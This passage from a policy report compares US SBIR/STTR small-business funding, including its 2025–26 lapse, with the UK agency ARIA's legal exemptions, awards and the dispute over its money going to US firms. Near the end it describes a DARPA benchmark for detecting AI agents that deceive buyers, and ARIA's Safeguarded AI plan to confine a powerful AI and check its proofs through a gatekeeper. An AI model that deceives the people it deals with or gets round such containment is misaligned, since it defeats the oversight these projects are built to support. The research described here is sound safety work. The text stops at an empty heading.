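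Her proposals on certification and facilities are more relevant to SABER's security barriers. She calls for cheaper and faster approvals and better access to government buildings and equipment, so that companies spend less of their own money before winning an award. DARPA could provide such access by letting a promising but uncleared team do its classified work at a government site. The team's staff would still need personal clearances, and the company would still need a sponsor. This would not help a university whose researchers are mostly foreign nationals. DARPA could give those researchers unclassified parts of the problem under a separate agreement that lets them publish, but it would first have to decide that their findings were safe for an enemy to read.

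## Small-business awards: the SBIR and STTR lapse of 2025 to 2026

The US government reserves part of its research money for small firms through two programmes, Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) and Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR). Congress let the authority for both expire on 30 September 2025 and took more than six months to renew it. During that time, work began under DARPA's SABER contracts with two large companies, Lockheed Martin and BAE, and DARPA opened CLARA to applications. Firms that relied on the reserved money had no new SBIR or STTR awards to apply for.

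### Three phases and who can enter

Agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of it for SBIR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Those that spend at least $1 billion must set aside another 0.45% for STTR. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) counts about $4.5 billion in new awards across 11 agencies in fiscal year 2023. The Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) made slightly more than half of them. An agency can award the money through a contract, a grant, a cooperative agreement or an other transaction.

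Suppose a five-person firm wants to build software that monitors the program flying a drone and hands control to a simpler program if the drone nears a safety limit. Phase I pays the firm to find out whether the idea is feasible, and Phase II pays for a prototype. In Phase III the firm sells the product or develops it further with funding from elsewhere. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2022) reports that from November 2021 agencies could award up to $275,766 for Phase I and $1,838,436 for Phase II without approval from the Small Business Administration (SBA), which oversees both programmes. The Department's new awards in fiscal year 2023 averaged about $735,000. Some agencies also let a firm skip Phase I if it has already done equivalent work with other funding.

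AFWERX, which runs the Air Force's small-business awards, describes Phase III in its *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026) as an authority that a contracting officer can use to hire a firm directly. Firms can't apply for it. The work has to derive from, extend or complete what the firm did under an earlier award. Since the firm competed for that earlier award, the government doesn't have to hold another competition, even if the new contract is many times larger. The Air Force counted 438 Phase III transitions worth $8.1 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Clouse's *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*. The average was about $18.5 million, although a few very large contracts may account for much of the total.

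To qualify, a firm must be for-profit, have 500 or fewer employees, and be at least 51% owned by US citizens or permanent residents. A start-up that was 60% owned by a doctoral student on a temporary visa would be ineligible even if it did all its work in California. Firms must also generally spend the money in the United States.

In SBIR, the firm may subcontract up to 33% of a Phase I project and 50% of a Phase II project. STTR requires the firm to partner with a nonprofit research institution, typically a university or federal laboratory, which must perform 30% of the research (Zhang, 2026, *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*).

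These rules exclude many of the organisations that do AI assurance. METR is a non-profit, so it couldn't lead an award under either programme. A university mathematician would have to join a company or start one. CLARA would have let the mathematician's university apply directly.

### How long an award should take

SBA's policy requires most agencies to notify applicants within 90 days after a solicitation closes and recommends issuing awards within 180 days. Both periods start when the solicitation closes, so neither limits time to award as this report defines it.

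GAO found that the Department issued 65% of its awards within the recommended time from fiscal year 2016 to 2021. Civilian agencies issued 85% on time, excluding the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, which have longer limits. The Army, Navy and Air Force made 83% of defense awards in 2021, so the Department's figure mostly reflects their performance and could be far from DARPA's. Clouse says that the Air Force issues most awards "within three to nine months" but does not say what date this is counted from. If it is counted from the proposal deadline, an award made at nine months would be about three months late.

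Some of the delay has little to do with the rules. GAO's 2019 report *Small Business Research Programs* found that some contracting officers had limited experience with these awards and heavy workloads. Applicants could also be slow to send the information that government contracting requires. A five-person firm may have no one assigned to handle such requests.

### Why the authority lapsed

Congress has usually renewed the two programmes for only a few years at a time. The House passed a one-year extension on 15 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs*, but the Senate did not agree to an extension before the deadline. Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs the Senate's small-business committee, wanted stronger checks for Chinese espionage and less money for firms that win many awards. Her bill would have capped each company's lifetime SBIR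 awards at $75 million. Senator Ed Markey, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to extend the programmes unchanged while the two sides negotiated.

They reached a compromise only after the Department had begun "threatening" to spend the reserved money on other things, according to Erin Neal, a lobbyist for SBIR firms whom Zhang interviewed. Neal thought this might have been what finally led them to agree. The compromise left out the lifetime cap and a proposed 50% cut to STTR.

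| Event | Date | Days after authority ended |
|---|---|---|
| Authority ends | 30 September 2025 | 0 |
| Senate passes the compromise | 3 March 2026 | 154 |
| House passes it | 17 March 2026 | 168 |
| President signs it | 13 April 2026 | 195 |
| First new defense topics open for proposals | 6 May 2026 | 218 |
| Those topics close | 3 June 2026 | 246 |
| 90-day limit for notifying applicants | 1 September 2026 | 336 |
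| Recommended 180-day limit for awards | 30 November 2026 | 426 |

The SBIR and STTR programmes had no authority for 194 full days, from 1 October 2025 to 12 April 2026. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026) gives the dates of the two votes. Almost four weeks passed between the House vote and the signature. President Trump had said in March that he would not sign any bills until Congress passed the SAVE America Act, an unrelated measure.

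### A firm with six months of cash

Suppose the firm with the drone software had $300,000 on 1 October 2025, spent $50,000 a month and planned to fund itself with SBIR awards. It would have run out of money at the end of March, about two weeks before the president signed the bill. If it had won an award from the first new topics, it could have expected to sign by 30 November 2026, 14 months after the lapse began. It would have needed another $400,000 to last that long. A Phase I award at the 2021 ceiling would then have paid for about five and a half months of work.

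Cutting costs would have meant spending about $21,400 a month instead of $50,000, which for most software firms means cutting staff. Small businesses have told GAO that the ordinary award delays of earlier years forced them to lay off staff or move them to part-time hours. Even a firm whose award arrives on day 180 will have spent nearly all of a six-month reserve.

Neal described her clients in March 2026 as "running on fumes". She said they found it hard to switch to other defense funding, which often requires more mature technology. Her clients sell to the Department and NASA, and some of their products have no civilian market. A firm that tests AI systems may be better placed because banks and hospitals might also want its services, but it would need time to find those customers.

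The lapse also held up firms in the middle of the process. AFWERX said the status of projects it had funded in 2025 but not yet signed would depend on its budget and on whether the military office that had requested the technology still wanted it. A firm that had won a competition could therefore wait through the lapse and still receive no funding.

Phase III awards continued during the lapse because they don't use SBIR money. A firm that had finished a Phase II project in 2024 could still receive a direct contract in January 2026 if an office with its own budget wanted the product. The lapse did the most harm to new firms, which the programmes are meant to bring in, because they had no earlier award to build on.

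The lapse probably had less effect on small firms that already worked with DARPA. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said in April 2026 that the agency spends about a third of its core budget on small businesses, according to DefenseScoop's *‘America’s seed fund’ is being revamped for modern warfare* (2026). He said it had spent another $190 million through SBIR and STTR in the previous year. A third of DARPA's fiscal year 2021 budget of $3.5 billion would be nearly $1.2 billion, about six times the SBIR and STTR amount. Most of DARPA's money for small firms therefore seems to go through its ordinary calls, which didn't need the expired authority.

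### The restart

The Department of War announced 91 topics on the day the president signed the bill. Its notice, *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization* (2026), says the topics would appear on 13 March and open on 25 March, but both dates had already passed. AFWERX's *Post-Reauthorization Update & Path Forward* (2026) gives a more plausible calendar, in which the topics appeared on 13 April, opened for proposals on 6 May and closed on 3 June. During the first 23 days, firms could question the topic writers but could not submit proposals.

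DARPA took part from the start, and five of its topics closed on 3 June. The Air Force planned to join every monthly release for the rest of the fiscal year. Coughter, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, found that the Department had resumed but most other agencies had not yet published new calls.

The Department moved this quickly because its Office for Small Business Innovation had kept working on the programmes while it had no authority to make awards. Funding returned more slowly than the topics did. The defense spending law reduced the SBIR budget for fiscal year 2026 in proportion to the time lost, and AFWERX expected a significant effect on its own budget. Agencies may carry unspent 2026 money into 2027, which should help firms that applied late in the year.

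The Air Force had been receiving about 10,000 to 12,000 proposals a year and making 1,200 to 1,800 awards, so roughly one in ten to one in six succeeded. The chances may well have been worse in 2026, because there were fewer releases, a smaller budget and a stated preference for larger awards.

### Awards of up to $30 million

The U.S. Congress' *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026) ended the lapse by renewing both programmes until 30 September 2031. It also creates Strategic Breakthrough Awards of up to $30 million over at most 48 months for firms that have a working prototype but no buyer yet. A firm must have won at least one Phase II award and match the new money dollar for dollar. Crowell & Moring's summary also describes firms with only a Phase I award as eligible, but under the act they aren't.

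The agency must complete the contract within 90 days of receiving the proposal. Unlike SBA's 180 days, this limit is a legal requirement, and it covers review as well as negotiation. Before a firm can apply for money from the Department, however, it needs a senior acquisition official to commit to putting its product in the Department's multi-year budget plan. It also needs matching money, at least 20% of which must come from the Department, outside Phases I and II. For a $30 million award, that could mean $6 million from a military programme and $24 million from investors. A company that sells a testing tool to one drone programme is unlikely to attract that much.

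The act limits breakthrough awards to 0.5% of an agency's whole budget for outside research, although the Congressional Research Service describes the limit as 0.5% of the agency's SBIR funds. If the outside research budget is $10 billion, SBIR receives $320 million. The agency could spend $50 million of this on breakthrough awards under the act, but only $1.6 million under the Service's description, which is too little for even one large award.

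The money comes from the agency's existing SBIR allocation. One $30 million award costs as much as 108 Phase I awards at the 2021 ceiling, so an agency that uses the new authority heavily will have less money for first-time applicants.

The Department has also started a programme called Accelerated Research for Transition to move Phase II projects into Phase III. It had not published the details by late April, but according to Inside Government Contracts' *SBIR/STTR Is Back and the Department of War Is Wasting No Time* (2026), firms will probably need a military office willing to share the cost.

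### Foreign ties and limits on proposals

Agencies already had to check applicants for foreign risks. The new law makes them look at a firm's patents, employees, investors, debts and technology licences, and at its connections to anyone on any of eight government lists. One is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. The agency must reject a firm if it finds that the firm's connection to a listed organisation or its affiliates poses a security risk. It may also reject a firm for any other security risk it considers serious enough.

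AI start-ups often have foreign-born founders and investors from several countries. A firm could win on technical merit, then lose the award because one small investor's parent company is on a list, and it might not learn why. Crowell & Moring tells clients that agencies must explain such a rejection in writing, but under the act agencies give explanations "as appropriate" and at their own discretion. A rejected firm may apply again in a later round.

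The checks could also slow awards to firms without troubling foreign ties, since someone has to trace each investor. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2026), published before the law passed, found that agencies had adopted only some of the 12 practices that SBA recommended for this work in 2023. To help with the cost, firms may spend up to $6,500 of a Phase I project's funds, or up to $50,000 in Phase II, on technical and business assistance, which now includes screening for foreign involvement.

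From fiscal year 2027, each agency must also limit how many proposals a firm can submit, and can set the limit per year, per solicitation or per topic. Neal said firms that depend on these awards usually have to submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two, and that a yearly limit "would be the death of some of these companies". AFWERX expects the Department to allow one proposal per topic. A firm could then still apply to any number of topics, so the limit would do little to reduce the number of proposals reviewers have to read.

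Two less prominent parts of the law may do more to speed up awards. Agencies must develop model contracts for all three phases, much as DARPA did for CLARA, and SBA must set up training for contracting officers on Phase III awards. The training addresses a cause of delay that GAO identified in 2019. SBA's administrator said in late April that new regulations would take three to six months to write, so the effects on award times won't be visible in the first new topics.

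### What an AI assurance firm can apply for

A firm can apply only if an agency publishes a suitable topic. Under a conventional topic the agency describes what it needs, while under an open topic the firm proposes both the problem and the solution. An open topic would suit a firm with a new way of testing AI systems that no military office has asked for. GAO found that open topics, which accounted for 41% of the Department's awards in fiscal year 2023, attracted more first-time applicants that year.

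That doesn't show that open topics produce better research or stronger companies. The firms that win are probably better than those that lose, so a fair test would have to compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. The labels are also unreliable, because at three agencies more than a third of the solicitations labelled conventional were as broad as other agencies' open ones.

The Air Force is now replacing its open topics with "focused" topics, in which firms can propose different solutions to a problem the Air Force has chosen. One of its conventional topics from April 2026, "Runtime Assured Autonomy", appears similar to the drone example above.

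DARPA's *Active announcement topics* lists 34 SBIR and STTR topics that closed between June and October 2026. Only one, "Influence Benchmarks for AI Systems", is mainly about testing AI. DARPA wants a simulated marketplace in which testers can watch how AI agents adapt, collaborate or deceive. For example, a tester might give a selling agent a faulty product and see whether it tells the buyer.

The topic seems to be for firms that have already begun such work. Its number ends in DV026, and AFWERX explains that a D in a topic's number means firms can go directly to Phase II. Of DARPA's 28 SBIR topics on the list, 21 have a D in the same position. An applicant would have had to show that it had completed a feasibility study with its own or someone else's money. That is easier for a company with paying customers than for two researchers who have just left a university.

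Proposals for the AI topic were due on 21 October 2026. If DARPA keeps to the recommended 180 days, it will sign by 19 April 2027, about seven and a half months after the topic appeared.

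## The law that frees ARIA from procurement and freedom-of-information rules

The UK's research agency, ARIA, has a much more secure legal position than the American SBIR and STTR programmes, which small firms couldn't get new awards from for six months because Congress let a law expire. Ministers can't dissolve ARIA before 2032, and it is exempt from both public procurement law and the Freedom of Information Act. These exemptions probably save it little time on research awards, although they are usually defended as a way to let it move quickly. Procurement law wouldn't have covered many of those awards anyway, and an information request doesn't hold up a contract.

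### What the 2022 Act allows

The *Advanced Research And Invention Agency Act 2022* lets ARIA do research itself or support others who do it. It can make grants and loans, invest in companies, award prizes, or provide money in any other form. It can also lend or give away property and rights. A single section of the Act covers all these options, whereas DARPA needed separate legal authority for its prizes and its other transactions. ARIA's "standard approach", however, is not to take shares in the companies it funds, according to Amin and Wichers in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*.

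Under section 3 of the Act, ARIA "may give particular weight" to the possible benefits of research that carries a high risk of failure. For example, a project with a 5% chance of producing £1 billion in benefits is worth more on average than one with a 90% chance of producing £20 million (£50 million against £18 million), but it has a 95% chance of failing, and a cautious public funder might not want to defend that. The section permits ARIA to favour such projects but does not require it to, although ARIA's then chair, Matt Clifford, wrote in ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk. ARIA applies that appetite to its science, but has a low tolerance for fraud, security failures and breaches of the law.

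Ministers can give ARIA binding directions, but only in the interests of national security. A minister could stop it from funding a laboratory with ties to a hostile state, but couldn't order it to spend less on AI and more on batteries to help the economy. Ministers also influence ARIA through the Secretary of State, who appoints the chair and most of the board and can attach conditions to its funding.

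The Act bars ministers from dissolving ARIA for ten years after 24 February 2022. After that, they would have to consult ARIA and get the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The ten-year rule mainly protects ARIA from a minister acting alone, because a future Parliament could still repeal the Act at any time and a government could cut the budget.

Kathleen Fisher became ARIA's chief executive on 2 February 2026. She had led DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which published the call for AIQ, and had earlier created a DARPA programme on high-assurance military software. DARPA is bound by US procurement and freedom-of-information law, while ARIA is exempt from the British equivalents. Her term at ARIA lasts five years, the longest the Act allows, and she could serve a second term.

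### How the procurement exemption works

Paragraph 17 of Schedule 3 to the 2022 Act exempts ARIA from procurement rules. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 applied to "contracting authorities", a term whose definition ended by excluding the monarch in a private capacity. Paragraph 17 added "or the Advanced Research and Invention Agency" to the end of that definition, so the exclusion also covered ARIA. The matching change to the Scottish regulations uses plainer wording, under which the term "does not include" ARIA.

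The Procurement Act 2023, which replaced the 2015 regulations for new purchases in February 2025, kept the exemption. Section 2 lists ARIA as an excluded authority, along with the intelligence services.

Because the law excludes ARIA as a buyer, the exemption covers everything it buys, from a research contract to a hotel booking. The exemption makes no difference to ordinary grants, such as one to a university mathematician for AI assurance, because procurement law generally doesn't cover public bodies' grants.

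Many research contracts were outside the 2015 regulations too. Under regulation 14, the rules covered research services only if the buyer kept the benefits for its own use and paid the full cost. Under ARIA's funding guidance, recipients own the intellectual property they create. So if ARIA paid a start-up to develop a testing method that the start-up could then sell, any other public body could probably have signed the same contract without a formal procurement. The exemption matters more for what ARIA buys to support research, such as consultants, computer systems and firms that help run its programmes.

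### What ARIA still discloses

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies mainly to the bodies listed in its first schedule, and the 2022 Act didn't add ARIA to that list. It did name ARIA in several other laws that use the Freedom of Information Act's definition of a public authority. Parts of those laws would otherwise not have applied to ARIA. Data protection law also applies, so a rejected researcher can request the personal data ARIA holds about them, which might include a reviewer's comments, but not the comments on a rival's proposal.

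The Environmental Information Regulations 2004 define public authorities more broadly, and ARIA answers requests made under them. On 21 October 2025 someone asked how it was meeting its legal duty on biodiversity. ARIA replied 28 days later, mostly with an annual report it had already published (*Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request*, 2025). The regulations could help someone find out about an outdoor climate experiment, or perhaps the energy used by a computing project, but not why ARIA preferred one method of proving software safe to another.

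ARIA also publishes information without being asked:

- Annual accounts, which the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, must audit and which ministers must lay before Parliament.
- An annual report on its work.
- A quarterly register of new agreements worth more than £25,000, with large amendments to older agreements and payments above the same sum.
- The outside interests of its board members.

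For each new agreement, the register lists the recipient, the value, the award date and whether ARIA held a competition. It leaves out the names of individuals. It also leaves out the date ARIA published the call, so readers can't calculate the time to award from the register alone.

### Awards without competition

The register in ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists 18 new agreements from January to March 2026, worth £29.8 million including any VAT.

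| Route | Agreements | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 | £23,616,017 | 79.1% |
| Direct award | 9 | £5,752,327 | 19.3% |
| Existing framework | 2 | £270,000 | 0.9% |
| Market assessment | 3 | £200,230 | 0.7% |

Two research contracts account for almost all the money that ARIA awarded directly. AI Sequrity received £3,466,035 for 12 months of work, and Callosum received £2,029,292 for 24 months. ARIA signed both on 12 March under Scaling Compute, a programme to make AI hardware cheaper and more efficient. The other seven direct awards were £50,000 to a photographer and £34,500 to each of six members of an oversight committee.

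Callosum makes software that lets different AI models and chips work together as one system. Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups* reports that the government's Sovereign AI fund chose the company for its first equity investment. That suggests ARIA picked a credible firm, but only a competition could have shown whether another firm would have done the work better or for less.

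The 79% share for competition depends heavily on one recipient. Convergent Research, which sets up research organisations that resemble start-ups, won two grants worth £23.1 million. Excluding those grants, ARIA awarded £516,017 by competition, including one grant under its Safeguarded AI programme. It awarded more than ten times as much directly to AI Sequrity and Callosum. One quarter is too short a period to show which split is normal.

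ARIA can also expand an existing agreement. In March 2026 it added £2.5 million to a basic research grant held by Sangtera, a company whose original award was about £1 million. The register doesn't list a route for amendments like this. Such amendments let a Programme Director put more money into a promising project without opening a new call. This is probably one of the fastest ways ARIA can fund research, but it is only available to those ARIA already funds.

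ARIA's guidance makes open competition the default for research funding but allows a direct award if it fits the agency's "commercial operating model". The register doesn't include the reason for each award, so AI Sequrity's competitors can see its £3.5 million award but not why ARIA didn't invite them to bid.

### Do the exemptions make awards faster?

The procurement exemption speeds up a research award only if procurement law would otherwise apply, which it often wouldn't, and if complying would take longer than what ARIA does instead. Under the 2023 Act, a public buyer must usually wait eight working days between announcing a winner and signing the contract. If a losing bidder sues during that time, the buyer generally can't sign until the court allows it or the case ends. The fixed wait is short, but a lawsuit could take months, so the exemption may help more by preventing a rare long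 delay than by routinely saving time.

ARIA must also use its freedom. Its forward plans suggest how much time it expects to save by doing so. The examples below come from the pipeline for April to June 2026 and the next quarter's edition, ARIA (2026).

| Planned purchase | Route | Estimated value | Call published | Work starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant on robot touch sensing | Direct award | £200,000 | April 2026 | April 2026 |
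| Partner for an AI hardware testbed | Market assessment | £5,000,000 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Partners for an atmospheric platforms programme | Market assessment | £3,100,000 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| Partners for a neurotechnology programme | Competition | £8,300,000 | September 2026 | December 2026 |

ARIA expected the competition to take about three months and the direct award less than one. But it allowed four months for one of the market assessments, so the route alone doesn't determine the schedule. ARIA warns that these estimates may change.

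The exemption from procurement law speeds up awards only if the time saved isn't lost elsewhere, and in ARIA's first year of programme funding some of it may have been. ARIA had aimed to have six programmes in delivery by December 2024, but only three were under way by the end of March 2025, according to its 2024–25 annual report. ARIA said it changed its timelines because of "early lessons from our tendering process". It was exempt from procurement law throughout, so that law can't have caused the delay. Even so, by the end of March ARIA, with a staff of 53, had signed research agreements worth £295 million.

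The argument that the freedom-of-information exemption saves time is weaker. A request doesn't suspend an award, so it could cause a delay only by taking up the time of the people who make awards. Most public bodies can refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 18 hours. A hundred requests at that limit would take 1,800 hours, roughly a working year for one of ARIA's current 86 staff. The limit doesn't count time spent deciding what to withhold, so the total could be higher, but ARIA could hire someone to do the work. DARPA has to answer requests under the US Freedom of Information Act.

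When Parliament debated the bill in 2021, ministers defended the exemption by saying it would spare a small agency administrative work. Opposition members tried to remove it, arguing that an agency taking risks with public money needed more scrutiny. A better defence is that reviewers and Programme Directors may write more frankly, and back stranger ideas, if they don't expect their notes to appear in the press after a project fails. The Freedom of Information Act already protects commercial secrets and some frank advice, but officials can't be sure in advance that a particular note will stay private. The exemption might therefore make awards bolder, but this defence gives no reason to expect it to make them faster.

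ARIA could settle much of this by publishing how long its awards take. The performance analysis in its 2025–26 annual report doesn't include this measure. ARIA launched the first calls for eight programmes, one more than its target, and responded to 96% of projects' quarterly reports within 30 working days. Fisher writes in her introduction that a team developing Arctic observation systems went from a concept to a field-ready battery prototype in three months, when traditional funding routes might have taken up to four years. But she credits an engineering partner's help, and the example doesn't show how long the team waited for its money. ARIA must already have the publication and signing dates for every call, so it could easily calculate a median time to award.

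### The checks that still apply

ARIA still has to obey subsidy control law, which restricts public money that gives a business an advantage over its competitors. It therefore uses different agreements for market organisations and for universities doing ordinary research. ARIA tells applicants who are unsure which category they fall into that they may need independent advice, so a university spin-out could have to pay a lawyer before it wins any funding.

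Before reviewing any proposal, ARIA verifies the applicant's identity, considers national security risks and looks for conflicts of interest. Its staff and their relatives can't receive funding, nor can any organisation that one of them controls or helps direct. Outside reviewers must sign confidentiality agreements and pass conflict-of-interest checks.

After selecting a project, ARIA does further due diligence based on the project's value, complexity and risks. It also publishes guidance on research security, the protection of sensitive work from theft or misuse. If a selected team has a collaborator at a foreign military university, ARIA may need answers about that link before it signs, even where procurement rules don't apply. According to its annual report, ARIA must take into account the government's standard for grants and follows the government's counter-fraud standard in full.

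### Who can apply

ARIA accepts applications from individuals, universities, charities, public research organisations and companies of any size. An organisation may submit any number of proposals if each describes a different project. ARIA's general rules don't require security clearances, although SABER does. Applicants don't need to find matching funds.

ARIA pays 100% of eligible costs, including a university's overheads, whereas the UK's research councils normally pay 80%. However, it pays in arrears, usually every three months, and only for costs the recipient can document. A small company that spends £20,000 a month would be at least £60,000 out of pocket before its first payment. The wait would matter little to a large university but could be a serious problem for someone working alone. ARIA may agree to monthly payments in exceptional cases.

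| Type of recipient | Share of research funding awarded in 2025–26, by value |
|---|---|
| Universities | 38.3% |
| Non-profits | 28.5% |
| Companies | 21.4% |
| Public sector organisations | 11.5% |
| Individuals | 0.3% |

These figures come from the annual report, which puts the year's new agreements at £221 million. Individuals therefore received about £660,000. Their small share doesn't show that the payment rules kept them out, because one person usually needs far less money than a laboratory. Smaller companies received 85% of the money that went to companies.

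Most applicants must do more than half of the project in the UK, measured by both cost and staff time. ARIA can make an exception if it thinks a foreign project would increase a programme's overall impact, but the applicant must say what it will do in the UK. A foreign company that promises to open a British subsidiary doesn't need one when the funding starts, as long as it shows a credible plan to create one during the project. These rules are more generous than the law behind the AI Cyber Challenge, which barred companies based abroad from winning cash.

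### The dispute over money going abroad

In May 2026 a joint investigation by Democracy for Sale and the Guardian reported that ARIA had awarded more than £50 million to US technology companies and venture capital projects. Normal Computing, whose parent company is American, set up its British arm three weeks before its £6 million agreement began, according to Amin and Wichers. The venture capital firm Pillar VC received £10.9 million for an AI fellowship scheme one day after it incorporated a British subsidiary. ARIA's rules allowed both arrangements, and would have let the companies set up their British arms even later.

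The reporters also found that ARIA had awarded almost £9 million to Rain Neuromorphics, an American chip company backed by Sam Altman, and that it was unclear whether the company was still trading. ARIA's payment records show that it paid three invoices from Rain, totalling £209,994, between 5 January and 13 February 2026, but these payments don't show what condition the company was in by May.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, told the reporters that the law requires ARIA to benefit the UK and that it was unclear how funding American firms did so. The Act requires only that ARIA "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the UK through economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life, and it allows ARIA to support work in other countries. A breach of that duty would be hard to prove. Onwurah's objection is stronger as a criticism of policy,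 because a lawful award can still be a poor way to help the British economy.

The minister Kanishka Narayan replied for the government in a written answer on 5 June, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2026). He said that more than 80% of ARIA's funding goes to UK-based teams and that money sent abroad came with conditions, such as a requirement to set up operations in the UK. His figure is consistent with ARIA's annual report, which shows that 14.6% of the funding awarded in 2025–26, or about £32 million, went outside the UK.

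However, the 80% figure is based on where teams are located, while the critics were asking who owns them. A British subsidiary of an American venture capital firm can count as a UK-based team even if its profits go to the United States. The two sides' figures are also compatible. The £52 million in the investigation's headline is about a tenth of the £514.1 million in ARIA's active research agreements in March 2026, so more than 80% could have gone to UK teams even if ARIA had classed all of the £52 million as foreign.

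ARIA's main financial protection is a royalty. Under its funding guidance, a recipient owes a "small" fee if it transfers or licenses ARIA-funded intellectual property to a foreign organisation, or if a foreign recipient commercialises the work. Recipients must also offer the resulting products to UK government bodies at a price no higher than other customers pay. The Act would have let ARIA buy shares, which would probably bring the public much more than these terms if a company became extremely valuable.

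Fisher defended the policy before a House of Lords committee on 8 September. ARIA pays organisations called Activation Partners to help turn research into businesses, and Paul Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of them were based in the US. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that he feared they would become "acquisition partners" and help foreign investors take the best of ARIA's intellectual property. Fisher answered that the partners had to spend all the money in the UK, and that a company's survival mattered more than where its investment came from.

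Fractile, a chip company based in London and Bristol, gives some support to each of them. ARIA paid it £1.7 million in the first quarter of 2026. In November it raised more than £500 million at a valuation above £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. It has survived and is still in Britain, as Fisher would want. Its investors include two British public funds, but also CapitalG, which Google's parent company owns, so part of any future profit will go abroad.

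Clifford had resigned as ARIA's chair before the hearing, after critics said that his new senior role at the American AI company Anthropic created a conflict of interest. Fisher told the committee that ARIA had no part in Clifford's decision to take the job and that its chair shouldn't have a conflict that gets in the agency's way. ARIA's board members agree its strategy and annual plan but don't choose which proposals to fund, which limits the risk to any single award. The published register of interests lists their outside roles. Finding out whether such a role had influenced the board's discussions would require its internal papers, and the Freedom of Information Act gives no right to request those from ARIA.

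## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: its calls, contracts and cancellations

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million ARIA programme that set out to build AI systems with mathematically checked safety guarantees. Under the original plan, experts and AI assistants would write a mathematical model of, say, a railway, along with the safety rules its control software must obey. A powerful AI, confined to a secure facility, would then produce the control software and a proof that the software obeys the rules. A much simpler program would check the proof before anyone used the software. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

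ARIA published six calls for the programme between April 2024 and June 2025. The agreements with known dates took 99 to 205 days to award. ARIA cancelled the largest award it had planned, an £18 million grant for a machine-learning organisation. It now wants teams to prove that security software can withstand attacks.

### The theory call

ARIA's theory call ran from 11 April to 28 May 2024. ARIA wanted researchers to design languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write models, safety rules and proofs. According to *Safeguarded AI Clarification questions*, a page of ARIA's replies to applicants, ARIA had up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards.

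ARIA also told applicants that a neural network would search for proofs and a rule-based checker would examine every step. If the checker accepts a proof, the claim holds for the model, even if the network is unreliable. But the network may fail to find a proof for a safe controller, and then nobody can use it. ARIA accepted this drawback and hoped that AI would get better at finding proofs.

ARIA usually asks for a concept paper first, but it told one applicant that it had dropped this stage to "optimise the process" and had given teams longer to write full proposals instead. Two stages would have meant two reviews, and applicants would have had to wait for the first result before finishing their proposals, as they did for AIQ. With a single stage, however, every rejected team has written a full proposal. ARIA reduced this work in its applications and software calls by limiting most proposals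 to four pages.

ARIA advertised the call on Find a Tender, the government's website for public contracts, although procurement law didn't require it to. The notice, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists the body that would review a challenge as "Not Applicable, see the ARIA Act 2022". ARIA doesn't say why it used the site, but it probably wanted to reach companies that look there for government work, since its own guidance makes open competition the default.

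Advance notices can also help applicants start early. ARIA (2024) posted one 34 days before the applications call opened, which gave a firm that saw it 90 days to find partners instead of 56.

ARIA's register for July to September 2024 lists a £51,560 Safeguarded AI grant to an individual, signed on 21 August (ARIA, 2024). The register doesn't show which call each award came from, but only the theory call had closed by then. Topos Research UK, a mathematics research organisation, probably won its original grant of £475,146 in the same call.

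### The applications and socio-technical calls

The applications call ran from 7 August to 2 October 2024, with £5.4 million for about ten teams. ARIA wanted pilot projects in fields where AI is still too unreliable for wide use, such as railway signalling, vaccine supply and clinical trials. Some teams would develop products, while others would take part as customers. ARIA held this call before it had any tools to apply, so that their builders would know what these industries needed.

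ARIA's call text, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists six selection criteria: contribution to the programme's goals, originality, a clear and feasible plan, attention to ethical and legal risks, a knowledgeable and motivated team, and benefit to the UK. ARIA used the same six for its software call in 2025. David Dalrymple, the Programme Director, led the selection with advice from reviewers inside and outside ARIA. He had to justify his recommendations internally before the final decision. Because he was putting together a set of projects, he could pass over a strong proposal that duplicated another.

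ARIA planned to notify applicants on 18 November and to sign agreements within eight weeks, by 13 January 2025. Its website listed the chosen teams by early April. They may include Lindus Health, which runs clinical trials, and Net AI Tech, which works on mobile networks. ARIA paid both for research in July 2025, but its payment records don't show which programme the research was for.

Researchers in law, economics and the social and political sciences could submit full proposals to the socio-technical call from 15 October 2024 to 2 January 2025. ARIA had £3.4 million to fund 18 months of work. The tender notice, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), includes the problem of how to set safety rules when the people affected want different things. For example, rail passengers might accept longer delays in return for a lower risk of collision, while freight companies might not.

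ARIA (2025) records an agreement with the AI & Democracy Foundation on 7 April 2025 that fits this call. The agreement was probably one of the first, because ARIA was still choosing teams or negotiating with them five days earlier. ARIA had also hired the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy without a competition, nine days after the socio-technical call opened. ARIA (2024) lists that contract as £85,560 for six months of research under Safeguarded AI.

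### The software call

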